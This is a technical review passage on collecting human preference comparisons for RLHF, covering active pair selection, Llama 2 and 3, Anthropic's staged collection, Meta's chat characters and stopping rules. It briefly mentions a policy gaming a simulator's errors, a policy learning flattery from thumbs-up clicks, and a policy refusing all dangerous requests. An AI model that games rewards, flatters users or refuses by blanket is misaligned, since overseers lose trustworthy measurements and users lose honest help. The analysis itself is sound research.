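A prediction near 50% isn't enough to make a pair informative. If all 100 ensemble members predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero and observing the choice would provide little information. If half predict 90% and the other half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and the observed choice is evidence for one half of the ensemble and against the other.

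For example, one prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Annotators might split evenly on both pairs, but only their labels on the second would teach the reward model which reading of the comment they preferred.

The method can therefore avoid the near-identical pairs that training tends to produce, as long as the 16 responses still contain a real difference.

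### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that information-directed collection with one million choices would match offline collection with one billion, a thousandfold gain. This projection is much less certain than the tenfold gain they measured, because their offline data ended at 200,000 choices and the comparison extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

They fitted the win rate w after n choices with the curve

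w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are estimated separately for each method. For any positive b, this curve keeps rising towards 100%. It has no way of representing a plateau at a lower win rate, so its continued rise is an assumption and not a finding.

A 100% win rate against the original policy is probably impossible. If the original policy already answers a simple question correctly, even the best possible policy will be preferred only about half the time. If this were true of 10% of prompts, no policy could average more than 95%.

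The projected gain also depends heavily on the two values of b, the exponents in the fitted curves. The number of offline choices needed to match n information-directed ones grows in proportion to n raised to the ratio of these exponents. The ratio has to be about 2.2 for the gain to rise from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at one million. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 times at one million choices, and 2.4 would give about 2,400. A modest error in the fitted exponents would therefore change the projected gain severalfold.

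A plateau could change the projected gain in either direction. If the information-directed method levelled off first, the gain would be smaller than projected. If the offline method levelled off first, no amount of offline data would let it match the information-directed method, so the gain would have no finite value.

The simulated feedback is another reason for caution, because the same simulator supplied the training choices and evaluated the final policies. A policy that learned to exploit the simulator's errors would therefore have appeared to improve. This could have inflated all the win rates, perhaps most of all for the method that learned the simulator's preferences most efficiently. Asghari and colleagues also say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, so another team would have to develop its own version to check them.

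### Why the √log M law still stands

A tenfold saving in data is consistent with the very slow growth that Aouad and colleagues derived, because their bound covers only pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, as in offline collection. The online methods use every earlier choice to decide what annotators see next.

More importantly, the bound treats the average quality of the pool as fixed, but the policy raises it as it improves. The KL limit also moves, because Asghari and colleagues penalised distance from a running average of recent policies rather than from the original policy.

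When the curve is nearly flat, a large saving in data can also come from a small difference in quality. If the offline gain followed a pure √log M law, 200,000 comparisons would produce a gain only 11% larger than 20,000 would. A new method that produced an 11% larger gain at 20,000 comparisons would therefore achieve a tenfold saving in data. By the same calculation, a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons would correspond to a 22% larger gain.

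### Random pairs are hard to beat

Asghari and colleagues changed both where the responses came from and how pairs were chosen, and other studies support the first change more than the second. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), tested pair selection separately by training policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO. In every run, the current policy wrote the responses and a model labelled them; only the choice of pairs differed.

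Their selective method first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write. It then picked the pairs of responses to those prompts that the policy itself rated furthest apart. With the same number of labels, this did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable policy's own responses are so informative that random pairs work well.

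Selecting pairs helped mainly by protecting against collapse. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on random pairs to become less harmful, its average score on general ability tests fell by 9.6 points with one judge, and results varied widely between seeds. With selected pairs, the score hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other policies.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Oh and colleagues tested a single selection rule, based on large differences rather than disagreement within an ensemble, and they trained without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues found that online training without a reward model was not competitive. They also developed their methods by trial and error in the same simulated setting, which may have favoured the more elaborate ones.

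Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) obtained better results from selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty language models wrote the responses, an ensemble estimated their quality, and another language model judged the selected pairs. The resulting datasets matched or beat those built with fixed selection rules, using as little as a sixth of the data. But the most successful rules chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and a rule that chose the most uncertain pair did worse.

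The best selection rule seems to depend on where the responses come from. Thirty models of different sizes produce many clearly good and clearly bad responses, and the earlier Fisher information calculation favours fairly large differences like these. A single policy late in training may have few pairs that far apart. Melikidze and colleagues also used a fixed set of writers, so they improved the choice of comparisons without repeating the full cycle.

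Some theory supports using the current policy without deliberately searching for uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses a method that always follows its current best estimate, and proves that the method's total shortfall from the best possible policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero. One intuitive reason is that if the method overrates a response, it will soon use that response and receive a label that corrects the mistake, which doesn't happen when data is collected offline.

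### What changes with real annotators

In all the language model experiments described so far in this section, models supplied the new labels. Models that simulate human labelers answer immediately and apply one consistent set of preferences. People take longer, and they may disagree most on the pairs that a selection rule picks.

There is much less evidence with human labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests a method for choosing which pairs to label, using both synthetic data and real-world preference datasets. Existing datasets are useful for such tests, but they have no labels for responses that a newly trained policy would write, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts over several rounds.

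*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studies control tasks, such as steering a simulated robot, rather than language. Its main experiments use simulated labels from a single source. The methods had difficulty in an additional test with crowd-sourced labels. The paper suggests that the annotators had several sets of preferences, which the algorithms could not easily capture, and leaves learning from multiple annotators to future work.

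Disagreement among annotators could be a serious problem for methods that select which comparisons to collect. If two groups of annotators want different things, a method that assumes a single set of preferences may keep collecting comparisons on questions that have no single answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) argues that developers should choose who judges a comparison as well as which comparison to collect, because annotators differ in reliability. It describes methods that choose both together.

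Frequent updates can also slow collection. A developer who updates the policy after every 64 choices would need more than 300 updates to collect 20,000, and annotators would have to wait for each one or work on slightly outdated responses. Intermediate batch sizes may keep much of the benefit, but Asghari and colleagues report only one update interval for their periodic method. Companies that collect human feedback in rounds, as Meta did for its chat characters, usually update much less often.

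### Levelling off without human judgement

Repeated preference training can also level off when a program provides all the labels. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether a proof is correct. In each round, the model wrote several versions of every proof. A program checked each version exactly, without human error, and measured how much it improved on the original. The researchers turned the results into preference pairs, mixed them with pairs from earlier rounds, and trained the model again.

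They did this separately for three goals: shorter proofs, proofs divided into more independent parts, and proofs that cite fewer outside results. The table shows how much the best of 16 attempts improved on the original proof, on average. The units differ between rows.

| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter proofs | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
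| More independent parts | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Fewer outside results | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | not reported |

For the first two goals, the second round added more than the first, the third added very little, and the fourth made the model worse. A team would have missed the largest gain if it had stopped after the modest first round, and would have expected too much if it had extrapolated from the second.

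Ahuja and colleagues think the model had already learned the most common and useful ways of rewriting proofs. Later rounds provided fewer new improvements and more narrow or noisy examples. The model wrote all the candidates itself, so even perfect checking could only identify the best ones it could already produce. The same limit applies when human annotators compare only the current policy's responses.

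*OptProver* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that writes proofs and then trains on its successful attempts, although it's unclear whether this is preference training. The first round brought the largest gain, and each later round added less. The paper attributes this to the remaining problems being increasingly hard.

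## What deployed systems report round by round

Repeating the whole cycle is cheap with simulated annotators, but developers of real products have paid people to compare responses for months. Their reports show how human comparisons change in later rounds and whether the models keep improving. These reports are harder to interpret than experiments because developers change many things between versions.

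### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two responses at each turn. Anthropic collected these comparisons in three stages. The last column shows how accurately the final reward model, trained on all three stages, predicted held-out choices from each.

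| Stage | Who wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The assistant before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The same assistant, usually with the best of 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none | 67% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to the responses getting better, which makes them harder to tell apart. They also found that the reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. They give three possible reasons: good responses may take more skill to judge, the dataset contains fewer of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores. Collecting more comparisons of good responses would fix the shortage but wouldn't make their scores less similar.

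If every pair in a stage had the same score difference, the Bradley–Terry model would put that difference at about 1.05 for 74% accuracy and about 0.71 for 67%. The earlier one-feature calculation implies that a comparison at the smaller difference provides only about half as much information, so the later comparisons might seem worse value for money.

In a controlled experiment, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons about helpfulness and another on an equally large mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture. The later comparisons were harder to predict but more useful, probably because they covered the kinds of responses that a trained policy writes.

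This result, which used human labels, agrees with the simulated rounds of Wolf and colleagues, where fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. However, Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so some of the benefit may have come from better judgement rather than fresher responses.

The harmlessness comparisons reached a limit much sooner. A policy could score very well on dangerous requests by refusing them all, which was easy to learn and left little to improve. To explore the assistant's weaknesses, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to provoke it and pick the *more* harmful response. The conversations therefore moved towards worse behaviour, and the data gave little guidance on how to write an excellent reply, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it.

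More comparisons under the same instructions would not have supplied that guidance, but the same crowdworkers could have recognised a better reply if asked to look for one. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training, and planned to ask future crowdworkers for the best response instead.

### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) documents a much larger collection, for Meta's chat model of that name. Annotators wrote prompts and compared two responses to each. Meta received 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the model during the collection.

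Meta had already stopped buying example answers written by annotators after collecting 27,540 of them. When its researchers checked 180 of these examples, they found that the trained model's own answers were often just as good. They concluded that annotators could spend more of their time on comparisons.

Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset and found that accuracy generally rose with both the amount of data and the size of the model. The researchers concluded that the reward models had "not yet saturated" and that more annotation would improve them further. They also assumed that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model would produce a better chat model. Razin and colleagues later proved that this does not always hold.

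A reward model can keep improving even as each new comparison adds less. The second batch quadrupled the total with 17,072 comparisons, while the fourteenth increased it by only 21% with 249,356. If accuracy rises by the same amount each time the total doubles, the fourteenth batch added about a seventh as much accuracy as the second, and about a hundredth as much per comparison.

The comparisons also became harder to judge. Annotators rated how much better the preferred response was, and over the 14 batches the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while strong preferences became less common. *Llama 2* attributes this to the chat model's progress, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses. The table shows how accurately Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models predicted annotators' choices at each rating.

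| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

A change in the mix of ratings can therefore hide progress. Suppose the four rating categories, from strongest to weakest, make up 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of an early batch and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a later one. The same helpfulness model would score 67.6% on the early batch and 61.7% on the later one. A developer can avoid mistaking this drop for a worse model by tracking accuracy separately for each rating.

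Some of the extra difficulty was deliberate, because Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. It also collected longer conversations, with the average example growing from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

The record of the five versions is less informative about the value of the comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators rated the two almost equally, and the largest model won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Meta also changed its training methods between versions. The third version got worse at writing rhymes after training only on responses from the version before it, so Meta began to include the best responses from all earlier versions. Meta also added PPO after the fourth version.

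### Old and new comparisons in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of preference collection and training. Meta removed a term from the reward model's training loss because it observed "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This remark is about the effect of that term, so it isn't evidence that preference data had stopped helping.

The term was a margin, m, which told the reward model to separate the scores further when annotators expressed a stronger preference:

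loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

One version of Llama 2's reward model loss used a margin of 3 for pairs labeled "significantly better" and 0 for those labeled "negligibly better". It raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%, and a version with smaller margins reached 63.0%. The gain shrank with more data for Llama 3. A margin gets more out of each label, which probably helps most when labels are scarce. NVIDIA's researchers gained more from using preference strength, but they had only about 7,000 pairs.

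In each round of Llama 3's post-training, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, using recent batches made the DPO data more similar to what the current policy wrote. DPO directly changes how probable the compared responses are, so comparisons of responses the policy no longer writes can do little to improve the policy. A reward model can still learn from them what people generally prefer.

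In discussing the same generation of models, the newsletter Interconnects describes a failed attempt to reuse preference data. Its author had worked on a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, that tried to improve one model with comparisons collected for another. This is an anecdote about a small trial, but it fits the other evidence that comparisons are less useful for training models other than the one whose responses were compared.

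Meta took several steps to keep the comparisons informative as Llama 3 improved:

- It drew the two responses from different models, trained on different data or by different methods, so that they were less alike.
- It made the prompts more complex after each round and aimed them at the model's weaknesses.
- It asked annotators to improve some of the preferred responses, either by editing them or by telling the model what to change.
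- It trained only on pairs that annotators had rated "better" or "significantly better".

Because Meta discarded close pairs, it had to collect more comparisons for each one it used, and that number would rise if close pairs became more common. Editing, by contrast, can add something that neither model would have produced. In the career example, an annotator could add the question about what the person used to enjoy, even if no model had asked it.

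Further rounds might still have helped after the sixth. Interconnects counts five preference rounds for Llama 2 and four for NVIDIA's Nemotron, and notes that nobody knows whether there is a ceiling. It suggests that developers work in rounds mostly for practical reasons, because annotation companies deliver data that way and small training runs help developers find problems early.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

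The fullest record comes from Meta's chat characters. Nie and colleagues report on 15 versions developed between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. They tested each post-launch version for seven days against the version then in use, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

Seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth of engagement. The exception was the twelfth, which was overfitted. The gains did not shrink steadily. The eleventh version raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and the fourteenth raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

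The characters also improved unevenly at following their instructions. Internal testers mildly pushed them to break from their roles, and a language model judged how often the characters violated their descriptions.

| Version | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 26.6% | 22.6% | 17.9% | 22.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |

The fifth version was worse than the fourth, but the sixth brought the largest improvement in the series. As in the experiment with mathematical proofs, stopping after a single disappointing round would have been too early. The improvement from the seventh version to the eighth was small in percentage points, but it removed almost a quarter of the remaining violations.

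Some late improvements came from finding a specific fault. The characters often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model favoured English responses. Nie and colleagues collected extra preference pairs to correct this bias and built training examples from failures in user traffic. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. General-purpose comparisons would probably have corrected the fault much more slowly, since most of them didn't involve Hindi.

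### New batches and an ageing reward model

Nie and colleagues also show how much the reward model learned from each new batch. They trained four reward models, each on all the data available by a different date in 2024, and tested each model on pairs from every batch. The table gives the results for "static" pairs, where annotators judged the last response in an existing conversation. Bold figures are for the newest batch in each model's training data.

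| Reward model's data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | **72.5%** | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | **72.1%** | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | **72.5%** | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | **74.2%** | 74.6% |

The reward models were 55% to 62% accurate on batches collected after their training data ended. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. This suggests that the new comparisons contained information missing from the old ones, since the previous reward model would otherwise have predicted them well.

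Accuracy on the older batches barely reflects this improvement. Training on three further batches raised accuracy on the September pairs by only 1.7 points, from 72.5% to 74.2%. A developer who kept testing on the September pairs would have concluded that three months of annotation had achieved very little. The score on all batches together rose by 9.4 points, mostly because the later reward models had trained on batches that the earlier ones had not.

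The old comparisons remained valid. Later reward models still predicted them well, and training on new batches only slightly reduced accuracy on old ones. But a reward model trained only on old comparisons could no longer predict preferences between the pairs that annotators were now seeing.

The contrast was even sharper when annotators chatted with a character themselves and judged each response as it came. The September reward model scored 60.8% on September pairs of this kind, but 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three batches, which is no better than guessing. Adding each batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to between 63% and 67%.

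Errors in the test labels probably make all these figures lower than the true accuracies. If a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 57% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 62%, and 74% would correspond to 90%. The correction widens the gap between old and new reward models.

In the table, the September reward model did about as well on December pairs as on October pairs, and nearly all its loss in accuracy appeared within the 25 days before the October batch. This is hard to explain by the policy's gradual change, because accuracy should have kept falling if the responses had drifted steadily away from the model's training data. Adding the October batch also did not improve accuracy on November or December pairs, although adding the November batch raised accuracy on December pairs by 6.4 points.

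Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct patterns of preference. Some of these patterns may reflect how Meta made the batch rather than what people want. Meta sampled some responses from a pool of models and produced others by having a model rewrite responses according to expert instructions. If one of these sources won most of its comparisons in a given month, a reward model could learn to recognise that source's style. This would raise its accuracy on the batch but might improve the policy little. Changes in the annotation guidelines are a less likely cause, since Meta kept the guidelines almost constant.

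A developer could separate these explanations by collecting two batches in the same month with different annotators and response sources, then training a reward model on one and testing it on the other. High accuracy would suggest that the model had learned about the current policy's responses in general, and low accuracy that it had mainly learned the peculiarities of the batch it was trained on.

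### Fresh prompts with the same labels

Some of the benefit of a new round may come from new user conversations rather than new annotator judgements. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% greater depth of engagement and 1.6% greater breadth than the other.

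In this test, the policy practised on the prompts and the reward model scored the results, so no annotator had to judge anything. The test is therefore not evidence for fresh comparisons. Even so, the gain in depth was almost as large as the 11.2% that the whole fourteenth version achieved. The two figures come from different tests and can't be subtracted from each other, but they suggest that fresh user traffic could account for much of a version's improvement.

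Differences in method may explain why ByteDance, unlike Meta, saw no improvement from five million new prompts. ByteDance did not choose its prompts for being close to what the current policy encountered, and its reward model overrated many of the responses to them. Meta replaced old prompts with more recent ones and favoured those where the policy's responses scored poorly or varied widely in score.

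Old prompts do harm, perhaps partly because they include earlier conversation turns written by an older model, which the policy tends to imitate. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before scoring it, so the reward model could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to emojis in the conversation history. Correcting the annotators' labels would not have prevented the increase.

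### What else changed between versions

Several other changes affected engagement while the annotators were supplying new comparisons. Nie and colleagues measured some of them in separate A/B tests.

| Change | Gain in breadth |
|---|---|
| Characters generate images when users ask | 1.7% |
| Characters also decide for themselves to send images, along with other improvements | 2.1% |
| GRPO replaces online DPO as the training algorithm | 1.52% |
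| Fresh prompts replace older ones | 1.6% |

These gains are large compared with the eleventh version's 4.47%. The new algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), generates several responses to a prompt and compares their scores. Nie and colleagues think it worked better than online DPO because it used the scores of all the responses. GRPO improved the policy by making better use of an existing reward model, so the gains can't be credited to new comparisons.

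To find out what a batch of comparisons adds, Meta would have had to train two policies that differed only in whether the reward model had seen that batch, and then test both on users. Nie and colleagues report no such test. The seven successful versions show that the whole process kept working for nine months after launch, but not that it needed new human labels to do so.

Meta was optimising for how much people used the characters, not for correct answers. The seventh version scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's assistant model of the same size. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 66.6% compared with 86.0%. These losses may be acceptable in a chat character but would be serious in a general assistant.

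Engagement may also leave more room for improvement than correctness does. Once a model answers a factual question correctly, another round can't make the answer more correct, but people can always tire of a familiar style and respond to a new one. Seven-day tests are too short to show whether an improvement will last or users are just responding to novelty. Engagement rose over the whole period, but Nie and colleagues caution that the model updates did not cause all of the growth.

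### How much human data developers still report

Developers with plenty of free feedback from users can still need annotators. Although millions of people were using Meta's characters, judgements by trained annotators remained the main reward signal throughout the project. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but decided against using these models directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

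Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. They often gave none to a useful clarifying question and waited for the final answer. A policy trained on these clicks would learn to flatter and avoid asking questions. Meta used the predictions only to help select example responses for other stages of training.

Developers have replaced more human work where a program can check the result. To improve Llama 3's coding, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic training examples and ran much of the code to find mistakes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that this was cheaper than intensive human annotation and did not depend on annotators' expertise. The model learned to imitate these examples rather than compare them, so they don't show that Meta needed fewer human preferences. In an interview quoted by Interconnects, Thomas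 Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said he would spend his entire alignment data budget on preferences.

Published figures on the amount of human preference data have become less detailed. *Llama 2* lists the number of comparisons in every weekly batch. For Llama 3, Meta published only percentages: 82% of comparisons covered general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tool use, and 5% other languages. The size of a published dataset, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, does not show how many comparisons a company buys for its own models or how many rounds it runs.

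The 2026 report on Meta's characters gives the number of versions and the date of each batch in its reward model tests, but not how many comparisons each batch contained. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 12-to-17-point gains took 10,000 new comparisons or a million, or whether Meta had to buy more each time.

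## How developers decide that a process has run out of value

Few developers publish a rule for when to stop collecting comparisons. Developers' reports describe how they collect the data and what they measure, but seldom explain how a measurement led them to stop. Meta's report on its chat characters comes closest to giving a rule. It sets a numerical limit on reward model win rates, but the limit applies to policy training rather than data purchases. Any account of how teams decide is therefore partly inference, though some of it can draw on older research about when to stop labelling data for other kinds of model.

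### Buying comparisons in batches

Developers often buy comparisons from annotation companies. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then use the early batches to find problems in the instructions. Teams usually have to discard more data from these batches than from later ones, and they hope to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week.

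If the batches are equally large, two-thirds of the data has arrived by the end of the fourth week. A team therefore learns whether the data was worth buying only after receiving most of it, so the practical decision is whether to sign another contract. A disappointing first week is weak evidence against the process, because the instructions may still need work.

Pausing collection can also be difficult because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book mathematics and coding annotators weeks in advance. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks of a contract without clear improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models they don't trust. Data that a team can't quickly use in training often goes stale.

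Developers can keep collecting preference data after it has stopped helping, or a contract can end collection while the data still helps. The number of batches in a published report is therefore weak evidence of when more data stopped helping.

Teams with their own annotators have more freedom to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 20 annotators at Skywork produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, and at that scale another week was a small commitment.

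### Learning curves from existing data

A developer can look for a plateau without buying new labels. The usual method is to train reward models on different fractions of the existing comparisons, for example an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of them, then extend the resulting curve to estimate what another batch would add. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) describes how such estimates help people judge when to stop collecting data.

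These estimates are very sensitive to the slope of the curve. Suppose a reward model trained on 64,000 comparisons is 70% accurate, and the developer wants 73%. At 1.1 points per doubling, the rate that Stiennon and colleagues measured, this would take a total of about 424,000 comparisons. At 0.9 points it would take about 645,000, and at 1.3 points about 317,000.

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, estimate a range for the amount of data needed to reach a performance target, instead of a single figure. They train on a series of growing subsets, then fit a curve of performance against dataset size to many random resamples of the results. In classification, segmentation and detection tasks, combining this range with the costs of collection roughly halved the risk of missing the target, compared with simple extrapolation.

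The subsets should be random, because adding batches in the order they arrived mixes the effect of more data with the effect of fresher responses. But random subsets can only show the effect of adding more of the same data, not of collecting fresher comparisons. The curve can also flatten because the reward model is too small, as it did for the smallest model trained on forum votes, so the test is worth repeating with a larger model.

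### Testing a new batch before training on it

Before adding a new batch to the training data, a developer can check how many of its labels the current reward model already predicts. If the model predicts them about as well as possible, training on the batch will probably improve it little.

Similar tests exist in active learning, where a model repeatedly selects examples for people to label. In *Hitting the Target* (2021), Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets. One rule ends labelling when the model correctly predicts at least 90% of a newly labelled batch. It stopped erratically with support vector machines, a fairly simple kind of classifier, but did much better with small neural networks.

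Developers can hold back part of a new batch of preference data and measure the reward model's accuracy on it before and after training on the rest. A clear rise, like those for Meta's characters, means the batch contained something new. This is more useful than a threshold of 90% accuracy, which would not suit preference data because label noise would usually keep even a perfect reward model well below it.

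If training on new comparisons barely changes a reward model's accuracy on held-back ones, the process may have run out of value. But careless annotators would produce the same result, since a reward model can't learn anything from random labels. The held-back portion also has to be large enough to distinguish a real change in accuracy from chance. For Llama 2, Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch, which at 70% accuracy gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 1.4 percentage points.

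Anthropic's later comparisons were the hardest to predict but more useful than the earlier ones, so low accuracy before training is not a sign of a plateau.

### Predictions that stop changing

One of the most reliable rules that Pullar-Strecker and colleagues tested needs no additional labels. As *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014) explains, the developer sets aside some examples, has each successive model predict their labels, and stops when the last few models almost always agree. The suggested threshold is a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.99, but users can adjust it to stop earlier or later. The rule reliably stopped close to where accuracy levelled off with support vector machines, but it failed to stop on one dataset with neural networks.

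In RLHF, a developer could have the last three reward models choose the better response in each of a few thousand unlabelled pairs generated by the current policy. If the latest batches of preference data changed very few of these choices, similar batches probably won't change many more. An agreement threshold of 0.99 may be too strict, because small changes in scores can reverse the order of two nearly equal responses.

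Stable predictions in RLHF may hold only for the current policy's responses. The next policy will write different ones, and the reward models may disagree about those. Active learning usually avoids this problem because it works with a fixed pool of examples. Reward models can also agree because they share a bias or are all too small.

*A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) divides the design of a stopping rule into choosing a metric, a dataset and a stopping condition. For RLHF, the dataset is probably the hardest to choose, because it goes out of date. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out that even in active learning, it is often unclear whether performance has reached a plateau.

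### Annotator agreement

Annotators disagree more often when the policy improves and the pairs become closer, so a developer who sees more disagreement may be mistaken in concluding that the annotators have reached the limit of human judgement. To separate these explanations, the developer can mix some pairs from an early batch into the new work. If annotators still agree on the old pairs, the new ones are harder. If agreement falls on both, the annotators or their instructions have probably changed.

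The limit also depends on what help the annotators have. Liu and colleagues relabelled pairs that people had already checked and measured how often the new labels matched the originals. People working without language models matched 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Labels produced by combining language models, human checking and similar, previously checked pairs matched the originals 93% and 84% of the time.

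The test favours the assisted method because people made the original labels with similar tools. Even so, a reward model that matches unaided annotators on objective questions may improve a lot from the labels of annotators with better tools.

Agreement can also rise without better judgement. At Skywork, annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. This is a sensible way to use a small team, but the resulting agreement rate is weak evidence about the harder pairs.

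### Win rates and the size of the test

In the most direct offline test, people say whether they prefer the new policy's responses to the previous version's. In Meta's pre-launch tests, annotators chatted with a character and compared one response from each model at every turn. One of the two responses, chosen at random, then became part of the conversation, so that the history would not favour either model.

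Such tests easily miss small gains. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 1.6 points, so a result must differ from 50% by about 3.1 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the new policy's true win rate is 52%, the test has only a 24% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance, known as the test's power, to 80% takes about 4,900 comparisons:

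n ≈ ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02)² ≈ 4,900

The table gives the number needed for other win rates.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 50.2% | 490,000 |

Meta's pre-launch versions won between 50.2% and 52.5% of comparisons against their predecessors, so a team running even a fairly large test could have mistaken several of these gains for a plateau. Suppose a team tests each round on 1,000 comparisons and stops after two consecutive rounds without a statistically significant gain. If every round produces a true win rate of 52%, the team has a 57% chance of stopping after the first two rounds.

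The numbers in the table are also too low when annotators judge several turns of one conversation, because those judgements tend to be similar. With 10 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between judgements, the required number of comparisons rises from 4,900 to about 9,300. These figures apply only to the size of the test. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that power calculations that ignore the machine learning model fail to predict how much training data the model needs.

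Developers can detect slow progress with fewer comparisons by testing the new policy against a much older one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if five successive versions each have a 52% win rate over their predecessor, the last has a 60% win rate over the version from five rounds earlier, and about 200 comparisons are enough to detect that. Meta's gains seem to have added up in roughly this way. The second version beat GPT-4o 38.5% of the time. Combining the next five versions' win rates over their predecessors gives a predicted win rate of 44.7% against GPT-4o for the seventh version, which won 46.2% of the time.

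This test can show that several rounds together were useful, but not that the latest one was. A developer who relies on it will notice a real plateau a few rounds late.

### A/B tests and the twelfth version

An A/B test measures what users do, but it requires a finished policy and, at Meta, a week of traffic. The result can also be inconclusive, as with the eighth version of Meta's characters, which changed breadth of engagement by −0.38% (95% confidence interval −1.7% to +0.95%). Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions after launch improved both breadth and depth, but the figures in their appendix show only six.

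The table compares the A/B results with how often the reward model rated each new version above the previous one, measured separately on prompts from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
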